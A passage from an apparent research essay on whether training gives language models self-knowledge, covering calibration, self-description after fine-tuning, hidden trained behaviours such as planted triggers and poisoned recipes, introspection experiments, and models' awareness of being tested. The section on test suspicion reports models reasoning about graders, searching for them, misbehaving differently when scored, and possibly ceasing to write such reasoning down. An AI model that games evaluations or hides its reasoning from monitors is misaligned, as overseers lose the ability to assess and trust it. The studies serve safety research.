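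The calibration also fails in the setting that matters most for outcome rewards, when models reason before answering. On mathematics problems, pretrained models were calibrated when they answered at once but underconfident when they reasoned first. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* proposes that a model is calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its answers before it begins to write. When it reasons at length, its answer depends on steps it hasn't yet written. The paper also predicts and finds that post-training can break calibration. So pretraining supplies a usable confidence estimate for short answers, but models that reason for thousands of tokens need another source for theirs.

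### Describing a behaviour learned in fine-tuning

Calibration concerns single answers. Other experiments test whether models can describe their general tendencies. Betley and colleagues (2025) reported that models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could state the behaviour, although no training example described it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) studied how small a change to the model is enough to produce this ability.

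The researchers fine-tuned models to prefer risky gambles, to write insecure code, and to play a game in which the model has to get the other player to say a secret word. They then asked the models questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?" The table gives the share of answers that matched the trained behaviour. The small adapter has rank 1 and changes a single matrix in one layer. The large one has rank 32 and changes all layers.

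| Trained behaviour | Small adapter | Large adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insecure code | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Secret word "ring" | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Secret word "spring" | 0.56 | 0.68 |

A rank-1 adapter for a matrix with 4,000 rows and 14,000 columns has 18,000 numbers, and most of the information in them is presumably about the behaviour itself. The description emerged without any examples of it in the training. The results for the small adapters are also slightly inflated, because the team reports the best layer for each behaviour.

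The team could replace the adapter with a single steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that they add to the model's activations whatever the prompt. Vectors found by optimisation did at least as well as the small adapters on all four behaviours. This suggests a simple explanation for the self-descriptions. A constant push towards risk that makes the model choose the risky gamble could also make it answer "risk" when someone asks what it prefers. That answer is accurate, and it counts as self-knowledge in the sense of information the model can report, but the model doesn't need a separate record of how it behaves to produce it.

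The vectors for risky choices and insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and using one in place of the other gave correct descriptions only 10% to 22% of the time. Removing everything that a risk vector shared with the code vectors barely changed its effect. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this self-awareness is specific to each domain. They compared only two domains, but if the pattern holds more widely, no single vector produces self-description for every behaviour, and selecting it takes more training as the number of behaviours grows.

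All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on models that could already follow instructions. The models could sometimes describe what this training had just taught them, so a model might also be able to describe habits it learns from outcome rewards. But the experiments don't show that the models already knew about their own habits from pretraining.

### Behaviours that models don't report unaided

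Models are worse at reporting a behaviour that appears only under a narrow condition. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) trained seven copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare marker or adding poisonous ingredients to fish recipes. The copies mostly didn't mention these behaviours when asked about themselves.

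Kutsyk and Zieliński then trained a reporting adapter for each copy. They first recorded the model's activations on its fine-tuning prompts and on ordinary prompts, and took the average difference as the direction of the learned behaviour. The adapter keeps this direction active while the model answers general questions such as "Is there anything unusual about how you respond?" Across the seven behaviours and a control without a hidden behaviour, the model gave at least one correct report in five tries for 66% of the questions. But in 29% of all answers, it reported a behaviour it didn't have.

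One experiment checked whether the adapter was only repeating its fine-tuning data. The researchers saved the French-switching model at five points during its training and built an adapter for each, using the same data and method. With its adapter, the model reported correctly on at most 8% of questions at the first two points, before it had properly learned to switch, and on more than 50% at the other three, when it switched reliably. At least for this behaviour, the reports therefore depended on what the model had learned as well as on the adapter's data.

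So a model's activations can contain information about its behaviour that never appears in its answers. This supports the idea that training could select existing self-knowledge instead of building it. But with the adapters, the researchers supplied the fine-tuning data, computed the direction and trained the model to express it, whereas a pass or fail on a mathematics problem provides no such guidance.

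### Self-descriptions that fit other models equally well

There is reason to doubt that pretraining teaches a model much about itself, because the pretraining text was written before the model existed. The text may describe earlier AI systems at length, but it can describe the new model only to the extent that the new model resembles them. Pretraining does determine many of the model's habits, since they follow from its weights, but that doesn't by itself give the model information about them.

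Blandfort and Pawar tested how specific models' self-descriptions are. They used nine behavioural tests and twelve model entries: six small or medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with each of these three entered both with and without reasoning. Each test has several conditions. In the test for giving in to pressure, for example, the model answers exam questions, and a user then insists that a correct answer is wrong. The conditions are the exam subjects, and the test measures how often the model abandons its correct answer.

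The model then predicts its own rate for each condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A model that predicts higher rates where it gives in more often scores well even if all its predictions are too low. Blandfort and Pawar asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general" and compared each model with the others, to separate self-knowledge from knowledge of AI systems in general. They chose the question wording on one part of the data and calculated the main results on another.

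| What the predictor sees | Model predicts itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 when asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 | +0.28 for a different model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 when asked about AI agents in general |
| Only how the other models behaved | – | +0.53 for their average rate |

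Asking a model about itself never beat the comparison. With the exact questions in view, the difference between the +0.24 and the +0.28 was within the margin of error. The average of *other* models' predictions about themselves did better, at +0.35, but averaging has an advantage over a single model's answers because it removes noise. In a fairer test, each model's predictions about itself matched its own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25.

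The test of knowledge in different exam subjects is closest to the reliability table. On that test, how hard each subject was for other models predicted a model's accuracy with a correlation of +0.83. But when models had only a description of the subjects, their predictions of their own accuracy had a correlation of +0.06. When they saw the exact questions, the correlation was +0.43 for their own accuracy and +0.40 for that of AI agents in general. These models could report only part of what is hard for AI systems in general, and only when they saw the questions.

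Some results are consistent with a little self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar removed everything that the other models' behaviour could predict, a model's own predictions from the exact questions still correlated with its behaviour at +0.12, with a margin of error that excludes zero. This might be because the model read the questions well, not because it knew about itself. On two tests of tool-using agents, where models differ the most, asking a model to predict its own behaviour beat asking it about AI agents in general by 0.20. But each of those tests had only seven conditions, and the models saw just the start of each task.

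The models may also have more self-knowledge than their answers show. On a test of misusing tools under pressure, predictions made from the exact questions scored +0.43 when they were about AI agents in general but only +0.06 when they were about the model itself, partly because many models said they would never misbehave. Across the six tests in which a high rate is harmful, models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below that of AI agents in general. Safety training is an obvious possible cause of these denials, but it doesn't fully explain the result, because asking about AI agents in general avoids most of the denial and the answers still fit other models.

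The large models were not measurably better than the small ones at describing themselves. On the four tests that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible.

All of these models had been through post-training, so the experiment doesn't isolate what pretraining taught them. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models may take a general picture of AI assistants from text about them. If they are right, reinforcement learning would mostly select from a general description of AI assistants, and making a model use that description more often wouldn't make the description any more specific to that model.

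The results conflict less with those of Bozoukov and colleagues than they seem to, because the two tasks require different amounts of self-knowledge. Answering "Do you prefer risk or safety?" takes one bit of information about a strong tendency that fine-tuning had just added. Ranking 23 exam subjects by how often the model gives in takes up to $\log_2 23!$, or about 75 bits, and concerns differences that no training stage had emphasised.

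### Fine-tuning on a model's own record

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach the missing knowledge. They fine-tuned each of four models on its own measured answers to a large set of yes-or-no questions about behaviour. Each model had to learn how much more often it endorses a behaviour when the endorsing answer is "yes" than when it is "no". A model with a strong tendency to say yes would answer yes to both "Do you like taking risks?" and "Do you avoid risks?" This tendency varies a lot between models, so general knowledge about AI systems helps little in predicting it.

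| Model | Correlation before fine-tuning | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 |

These are correlations between each model's predictions and its own behaviour at that stage, on 40 categories of question left out of training. In the first column, three of the four models did well without any fine-tuning on records of their own behaviour, which is some of the best evidence that self-knowledge can exist before such training. But the prompts showed examples of the questions and asked how often the model would answer yes, so a tendency to say yes may have raised both the predicted and the actual rate of yes answers.

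The improvement from fine-tuning carried over to only some of the other tests. On a test of demographic bias in decisions such as loans, the models' correlations rose by between 0.04 and 0.41. Fine-tuning had also changed the models' behaviour. In three of the four, it became more like that of other models and so easier to predict without self-knowledge. After Blandfort and Pawar corrected for this, gains of 0.07 to 0.29 remained. They found no consistent gain in how well the models predicted their exam accuracy or whether they would give in to pressure.

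A second kind of training set covered only the difference between the model and a typical language model. This should have been the most direct way to teach what is specific to the model. On the bias test, the corrected gain grew to 0.40 for Gemma and 0.11 for Llama, but DeepSeek's became slightly negative. DeepSeek instead improved at predicting when it would give in to pressure.

If these models had a general self-model that only needed activating, training on one kind of self-description should have improved most others. Instead, the models improved only on kinds close to the training data, and different models improved on different kinds. Ten bits may be enough to bring out one existing habit, but in these experiments each kind of self-description needed its own examples, based on measurements of the model being trained.

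## What comparisons of training stages show

The Allen Institute publishes copies of its Olmo models saved after each stage of training, so researchers can test the same model before and after reinforcement learning, the last stage. If on-policy training teaches a model about itself, self-knowledge should grow most during that stage. If the objection is right, it should grow little then, or only in ways that take few bits, such as using existing knowledge more often.

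### Noticing an inserted concept

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tests whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. The researchers record the activations in one layer while the model reads "Tell me about bread", then subtract the average for 100 unrelated words. The difference, $v_c$, is a list of numbers that represents bread. They add it to the activations $h$ while the model answers a question:

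$$h'=h+\alpha\,v_c,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The prompt explains that the researchers insert a "thought" in half of the trials, and asks whether the model detects one and what it is about. A second language model then marks whether the answer claims to have noticed anything.

Naming the concept is easier than detecting the insertion, because adding the numbers for bread already pushes the model towards the word "bread". To detect the insertion, the model has to answer differently when nothing was inserted. The main score is therefore the hit rate minus the false alarm rate, which is zero for a model that always says yes.

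The finished version of Google's Gemma 3 27B detected 38% of insertions across 500 concepts and raised no false alarms. It detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63 others. The pretrained version reported noticing something in about 40% of trials, whether or not the researchers had inserted anything.

To find the stage responsible, the team tested Olmo 3.1 32B and trained its fine-tuned version further on 5,000 randomly chosen preference pairs.

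| Model | Hits minus false alarms, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning (official version) | −11.5 |
| After preference optimisation (official version) | +9.8 |
| Fine-tuned version, then 5,000 preference pairs | +14.4 |
| The same, with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| The same, with every label reversed | −21.8 |
| Fine-tuned version, then imitation of the better answers only | −13.5 |
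| Pretrained version, then 5,000 preference pairs | +8.4 |

(A negative score means that the model claims to notice something more often when nothing is there. This may be because the second model counts garbled answers as misses, and strong insertions garble some answers.)

The ability came from the contrast between better and worse answers, since imitating the better answers alone didn't produce it. Two other training rules that use the contrast gave +12.8 and +14.3. But the result depends on a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. The best of the three values tried gave +14.4, and the other two gave +5.8 and −0.3.

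### What 5,000 labels can contain

Each label shows which of two answers is better, so 5,000 labels contain at most 5,000 bits. If each pair of answers has 1,000 tokens at one bit per token, the 5,000 pairs contain 5 million bits.

The shuffled run helps separate the two. It used the same texts, but a coin flip decided which answer in each pair counted as better. By the replay argument, any advantage of the real run over the shuffled one comes from at most 5,000 bits, less than 0.1% of R1-Zero's ceiling. The true figure is probably lower, because a reader can often tell which answer is better without seeing the label. If the reader would be right nine times in ten, each label adds only 0.47 bits, or about 2,300 bits for the run.

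Shuffled labels also raised the score, from −11.5 to +0.6, so the correct labels account for about 14 of the 26 points gained. The other 12 presumably reflect a change in how readily the model says yes, since a score near zero means it still can't tell the two kinds of trial apart.

The labels also had little to do with the ability they produced. Training only on multilingual pairs gave +14.9, and training only on mathematics pairs gave +7.8. Leaving out any one subject still gave at least +8.3. A label that marks one mathematics answer as better than another doesn't describe the model's activations. So a signal of one bit per example, as sparse as an outcome reward, can produce a form of self-knowledge that it doesn't describe. This counts against the premise that the training signal has to supply the self-model's contents.

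The result is still far from showing a detailed self-model. The model trained on 5,000 pairs both detected the insertion and named the right concept in only 7.0% of trials, compared with 3.6% after training with shuffled labels. The test also covers only the model's state at one moment, so a model could do well on it without being able to estimate how often it gets sums wrong.

### New circuit or hidden ability?

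The researchers traced how Gemma notices an insertion. Some features in its later layers, which they call gates, push the answer towards "no" by default. An inserted concept activates many features in earlier layers, and these turn the gates down. When the researchers restored the most important gates to their normal values during an insertion, hits fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

In the pretrained model, the strongest gate reacted much less to insertions, and two others lacked the usual pattern. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* concludes that post-training develops this circuit. This is one of the better examples of training building something new, although the new part may be small. Some of the earlier features respond to ordinary subjects, such as geology when the concept is granite, and pretraining probably supplied those. If so, post-training only had to connect them to a default "no".

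Victor Godet objected in 2025 that an insertion may simply push the model towards saying yes to any question. The absence of false alarms doesn't rule this out, because the trials that test for false alarms have no insertion. The team also took pairs of concepts that the model detects easily and inserted the difference between them, first in one direction and then in the other. If a single "yes" direction explained the results, the model could detect at most one of the two insertions, but it detected both for 23.3% of pairs. A push towards yes therefore can't explain the whole effect, though it may explain part of it.

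Other experiments show that finished models can do more than they normally report. Training models to refuse harmful requests may also teach them to deny having internal states. The researchers found the direction in the activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and removed it from Gemma. At half the usual insertion strength, hits rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, Olmo the least. Removing a random direction of the same size mostly did not help.

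The team also trained a single vector of 5,376 numbers and added it to Gemma's activations on every prompt. Training used 400 concepts and gave the model the correct report to imitate. On 100 other concepts, hits rose by 75 percentage points and correct naming by 55, still without false alarms. At two bits per number, the vector holds about 11,000 bits. It can't contain a list of the new concepts, and the layers that mattered stayed largely the same, so the vector elicits an ability the model already had.

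In Olmo's training, reinforcement learning comes after preference optimisation, and false alarms had already fallen to nearly zero by then. The paper credits preference optimisation with the ability, but none of its own training runs used outcome rewards, so its results don't rule out later stages strengthening the ability. Google's finished Gemma scored +38.2, while the team's preference training on the pretrained Gemma reached only +4.6 at best. Google's full procedure evidently includes something that the team's preference pairs lacked, but the comparison doesn't show whether it was reinforcement learning.

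### Recognising its own text

A model can also react differently to its own writing without identifying it as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey measure this with the entropy of the model's next-token predictions. If a model is more certain about what comes next after its own text than after similar text by another model, its predictions reflect who wrote the text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answers to the same 20 prompts from itself and four other models. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers, and lower still when these appeared in the assistant's part of a conversation. The pretrained version's entropy was almost the same on the Instruct model's answers as on the others. Llama's answers might have been easier to predict, so they had five models read one another's answers. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own answers. The difference was close to zero for models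 with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats (0.14 to 0.58 bits) at about 70 billion.

This kind of recognition needs no stored description of the model's style, because the model can get evidence about the author by comparing each token with the prediction it has just made. A token's surprise, $S$, is the information it carries given that prediction. When the model draws its own tokens, the average surprise is the entropy $H$ of the prediction. Another writer's text will usually have an average surprise above or below $H$.

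Asvin G. and Lindsey tested how one added token changes the entropy of the next prediction, and found roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H}\approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H}+\beta.$$

Suppose the entropy is 1 nat and the added token has a surprise of 2 nats. The fraction on the right is then 1, and entropy changes by the proportion $a+\beta$. On the model's own text the fraction averages zero, so the average proportional change is $\beta$. The pretrained and finished models had similar values of $a$, but $\beta$ was near zero in the pretrained model and strongly negative in the finished model's chat format. Entropy therefore fell in that format even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected.

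Post-training therefore seems to build on a response to surprise that pretraining had already created. The researchers could also raise or lower entropy by changing the activations that represent surprise, so the link between surprise and entropy is more than a correlation. It is still not fully clear how the model recognises its own text. Style or a record of what it had planned to write may also contribute.

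In Olmo 3 32B, the effect was essentially absent after pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had lower entropy on its own text in the assistant's turn, but higher entropy on it in the user's turn or in plain text. After preference optimisation, it had lower entropy on its own text in all three formats. Reinforcement learning modestly increased this difference, most of all outside the assistant's turn.

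The effect was present before reinforcement learning began, so it did not require on-policy training. This weakens the argument that a model can learn to recognise itself only through the loop from its outputs back to its inputs. It also means that the few bits in outcome rewards can't have created the effect.

The small gain from reinforcement learning may not reflect better recognition either. Asvin G. and Lindsey cite work showing that clipping, a standard safeguard in the update, lowers entropy even when rewards are random. Each Olmo version also read its own new text, while the comparison texts stayed the same. If reinforcement learning made Olmo's writing more predictable, the gap would widen without the model recognising itself any better. The researchers leave open that on-policy training could produce a different kind of recognition from the one they measured.

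Models can sometimes report that they didn't write a text, but this uses a different mechanism. In one test, researchers asked Llama to think of a food and began its answer with "Haggis is". They then asked whether someone else had written the beginning. Llama gave the correct answer a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 across five topics. When the researchers replaced its stored activations for the user's question with those for a question about haggis, the probability fell below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth.

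The model was apparently comparing the answer with a record of what it had planned to write. Changing only the part of the activations related to surprise and entropy did not change its judgment about whether it had written the answer. So the information that affects a model's predictions about its own text differs from the information it uses to answer questions about authorship, and training that strengthens one need not improve the other.

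### Suspecting a test

Reinforcement learning has a clearer effect on how often models say they may be in a test. This is knowledge of their situation, and teaching it takes few bits if the model has already learned to recognise tests from text it has read.

The best-known rise in reasoning about being tested comes from OpenAI's o3. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied it with OpenAI in September 2025, and Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed up in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), on OpenAI's alignment research blog. During one stretch of reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, the share of attempts in which o3 reasoned that it was in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and this training included none.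 The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

If $q$ is the old share and $q'$ the new one, the information needed to make this change is

$$D=q'\log_2\frac{q'}{q}+(1-q')\log_2\frac{1-q'}{1-q}.$$

With $q=0.02$ and $q'=0.206$, this gives about 0.45 bits. Learning to make such remarks from rewards would still take many attempts, as with any selected behaviour. The model already made them at a starting share of 2%, so the rise looks more like elicitation than new knowledge.

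Longer reasoning doesn't account for the rise in what Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, which is any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the scenario. In a test where the model may falsify a log, metagaming rose while reasoning length stayed about the same. Longer reasoning could still explain an increase in the narrower category of mentioning a test, since a model that writes more has more chances to do so.

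In another test, the prompt said that the model was being evaluated and that scoring *above* a threshold would block its deployment. Remarks about the evaluation became more common during training with this prompt, but not when the prompt said that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. Both prompts revealed the test, so the model must have become more likely to reason about the consequences, not better at detecting a test.

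The post suggests that thinking about graders may be broadly useful for earning rewards. During training, the model began to search its surroundings for a grader it assumed existed. But successful cheating remained very rare in the training tasks, so any benefit probably didn't come mainly from cheating. The model's reasoning about graders was also often inaccurate. For example, it used "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, for many things related to testing, and mentioned it more often than OpenAI.

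OpenAI has seen the same kind of increase in more recent training runs. According to the blog post *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic also reported that evaluation awareness rose steadily during reinforcement learning of Claude Opus 4.5.

Olmo allows a closer comparison. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) gave each version of Olmo 1,000 prompts from a test of honesty and sampled three answers to each. A second model scored whether each answer showed awareness of being tested. The blog post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* (June 2026) used 444 prompts, mostly harmful requests, and sampled eight answers to each.

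| Stage | Heidari and colleagues, 7B | Heidari and colleagues, 32B | Blog post, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.5% | 0.9% | about 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% | higher |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% | much lower than after fine-tuning |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2% | 6.1% | about 1.5 times the share early in this stage |

The 32B model's rise from 3.8% to 6.1% is less impressive than it looks, because nearly all of these answers were rated as "weak or ambiguous" awareness. Explicit awareness or a strategic response to it appeared in about 0.5% of the pretrained model's answers and 0.1% of the final model's. The smaller model also ended slightly below the level it had reached after supervised fine-tuning.

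Two finished Olmo models provide better evidence that reinforcement learning raises the share of responses that mention being tested. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that Olmo 3.1 Think has the same pretraining, fine-tuning, preference and reinforcement learning data as Olmo 3 Think, but had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. An earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that Olmo 3.1 Think mentioned being tested about twice as often as Olmo 3 Think. In the blog post's checkpoints, the share rose on all five sets of safety prompts during reinforcement learning.

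The first rise, after supervised fine-tuning, probably came from the model imitating how another model talks. The post examined 6,735 safety prompts that appear in both the fine-tuning and the preference data. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the fine-tuning answers, and 21% of them mention a possible test.

The fall after preference optimisation is harder to explain. The preferred answers mentioned tests 8% of the time and the rejected ones 1.6%. The post attributes the fall to 8% being lower than 21%, but a commenter points out that preference optimisation depends on the contrast within each pair, which here favours mentioning tests. Something else about the preferred answers may have caused the fall. Heidari and colleagues found no such fall in the 32B model, so the effect may also depend on the prompts.

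The two studies measure slightly different things. Many of the blog post's prompts are attempts to make a model break its rules, and a model may suspect that a user is testing its limits without believing that a developer is evaluating it.

Heidari and colleagues also looked for information that the models don't express. They took the average difference in activations between prompts that announced a real user and prompts that announced an evaluator, then used this direction to separate test questions from ordinary conversations. It already did so to some extent in the pretrained models. The separation improved after supervised fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. (Test questions also differ from ordinary chat in style, so the direction may partly detect that.)

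This fits the view that reinforcement learning mainly changes how often a model expresses a distinction it can already make. But the direction hardly predicted which prompts would lead a model to remark on testing, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model. Adding the direction to the activations did make these remarks more common in most of the models tested, so the two are loosely connected.

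It is also unclear whether thinking about being tested changes a model's behavior. The Goodfire study found that models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in answers that mentioned a test. Some of that gap arises because models refuse the most test-like prompts anyway. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites conflicting experiments. Adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often one set of models acted covertly, but had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

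Counting remarks can also mislead, because later training can teach a model to stop making them. Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% in the log test but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the test about blocked deployment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model stopped reasoning this way in the log test or only stopped writing it down.

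### Calibration before and after reinforcement learning

Calibration is closer to the reliability table because both concern how often the model is right. The available evidence suggests that ordinary outcome rewards make calibration worse.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with GRPO and tested it on the 2024 AIME, sampling eight answers per problem. They measured overconfidence by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and calculating

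$$\mathrm{PCE}=\sum_{m:\,c_m>a_m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,(c_m-a_m).$$

Here $c_m$ is the average confidence in group $m$, $a_m$ is the share of its answers that are right, $n_m$ is the size of the group and $N$ is the total number of answers. The sum includes only groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

During training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The variance in confidence between answers fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so confidence had less room to distinguish good answers from bad ones. These results come from one 8-billion-weight model tested on 30 problems. Ma and colleagues don't specify whether "confidence" in this experiment comes from token probabilities or from what the model states, and only the second would be a self-report.

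*Beyond Binary Rewards* also found that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, and that rewarding accurate confidence improves it. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) argues that some reported gains in skill come partly from models confidently answering questions they used to decline. This is consistent with how a pass-or-fail reward favours guessing.

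Ma and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model can earn the full reward for correctness by putting all its probability on one right attempt. Nothing in the reward keeps probability spread over other answers, and this certainty can carry over to new problems where the model's answer is wrong. This explains well why confidence based on token probabilities would rise.

Their second explanation is that the updates for accuracy and calibration conflict. If a model is overconfident, and its right answers are more confident than its wrong ones, then making right answers more common also raises its average confidence. But they calculate the direction of the calibration update with accuracy held fixed. Suppose a model is right half the time and states 90% confidence when right and 80% when wrong, so its average confidence is 85%, which is 35 points too high. If training turns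 one wrong answer in every hundred attempts into a right one, accuracy rises by one point and average confidence by only 0.1 points, so overconfidence falls. For overconfidence to rise, training must also make the model more confident in answers of the same quality.

Whatever the cause, the damage is evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically produce self-knowledge. The passes and fails contained enough information to correct the model's confidence, but the update made it less accurate.

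Ma and colleagues then changed how the update uses the same results. Their method has the model state its confidence after each answer and rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately. The confidence target is based partly on the whole group's pass rate, which GRPO already calculates, so the method uses no extra information from outside.

On five sets of mathematics problems, the new method reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.435 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.128, and it matched the accuracy of ordinary GRPO. In the same study, the reward from *Beyond Binary Rewards* also improved calibration, but accuracy was 4.3% lower than with the new method. *Beyond Binary Rewards* itself reports that its reward kept accuracy strong.

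These gains show that outcomes can teach a model to report something about its own reliability, but not how detailed that knowledge is. A model could bring its average calibration error to zero by giving its overall success rate as its confidence on every question.
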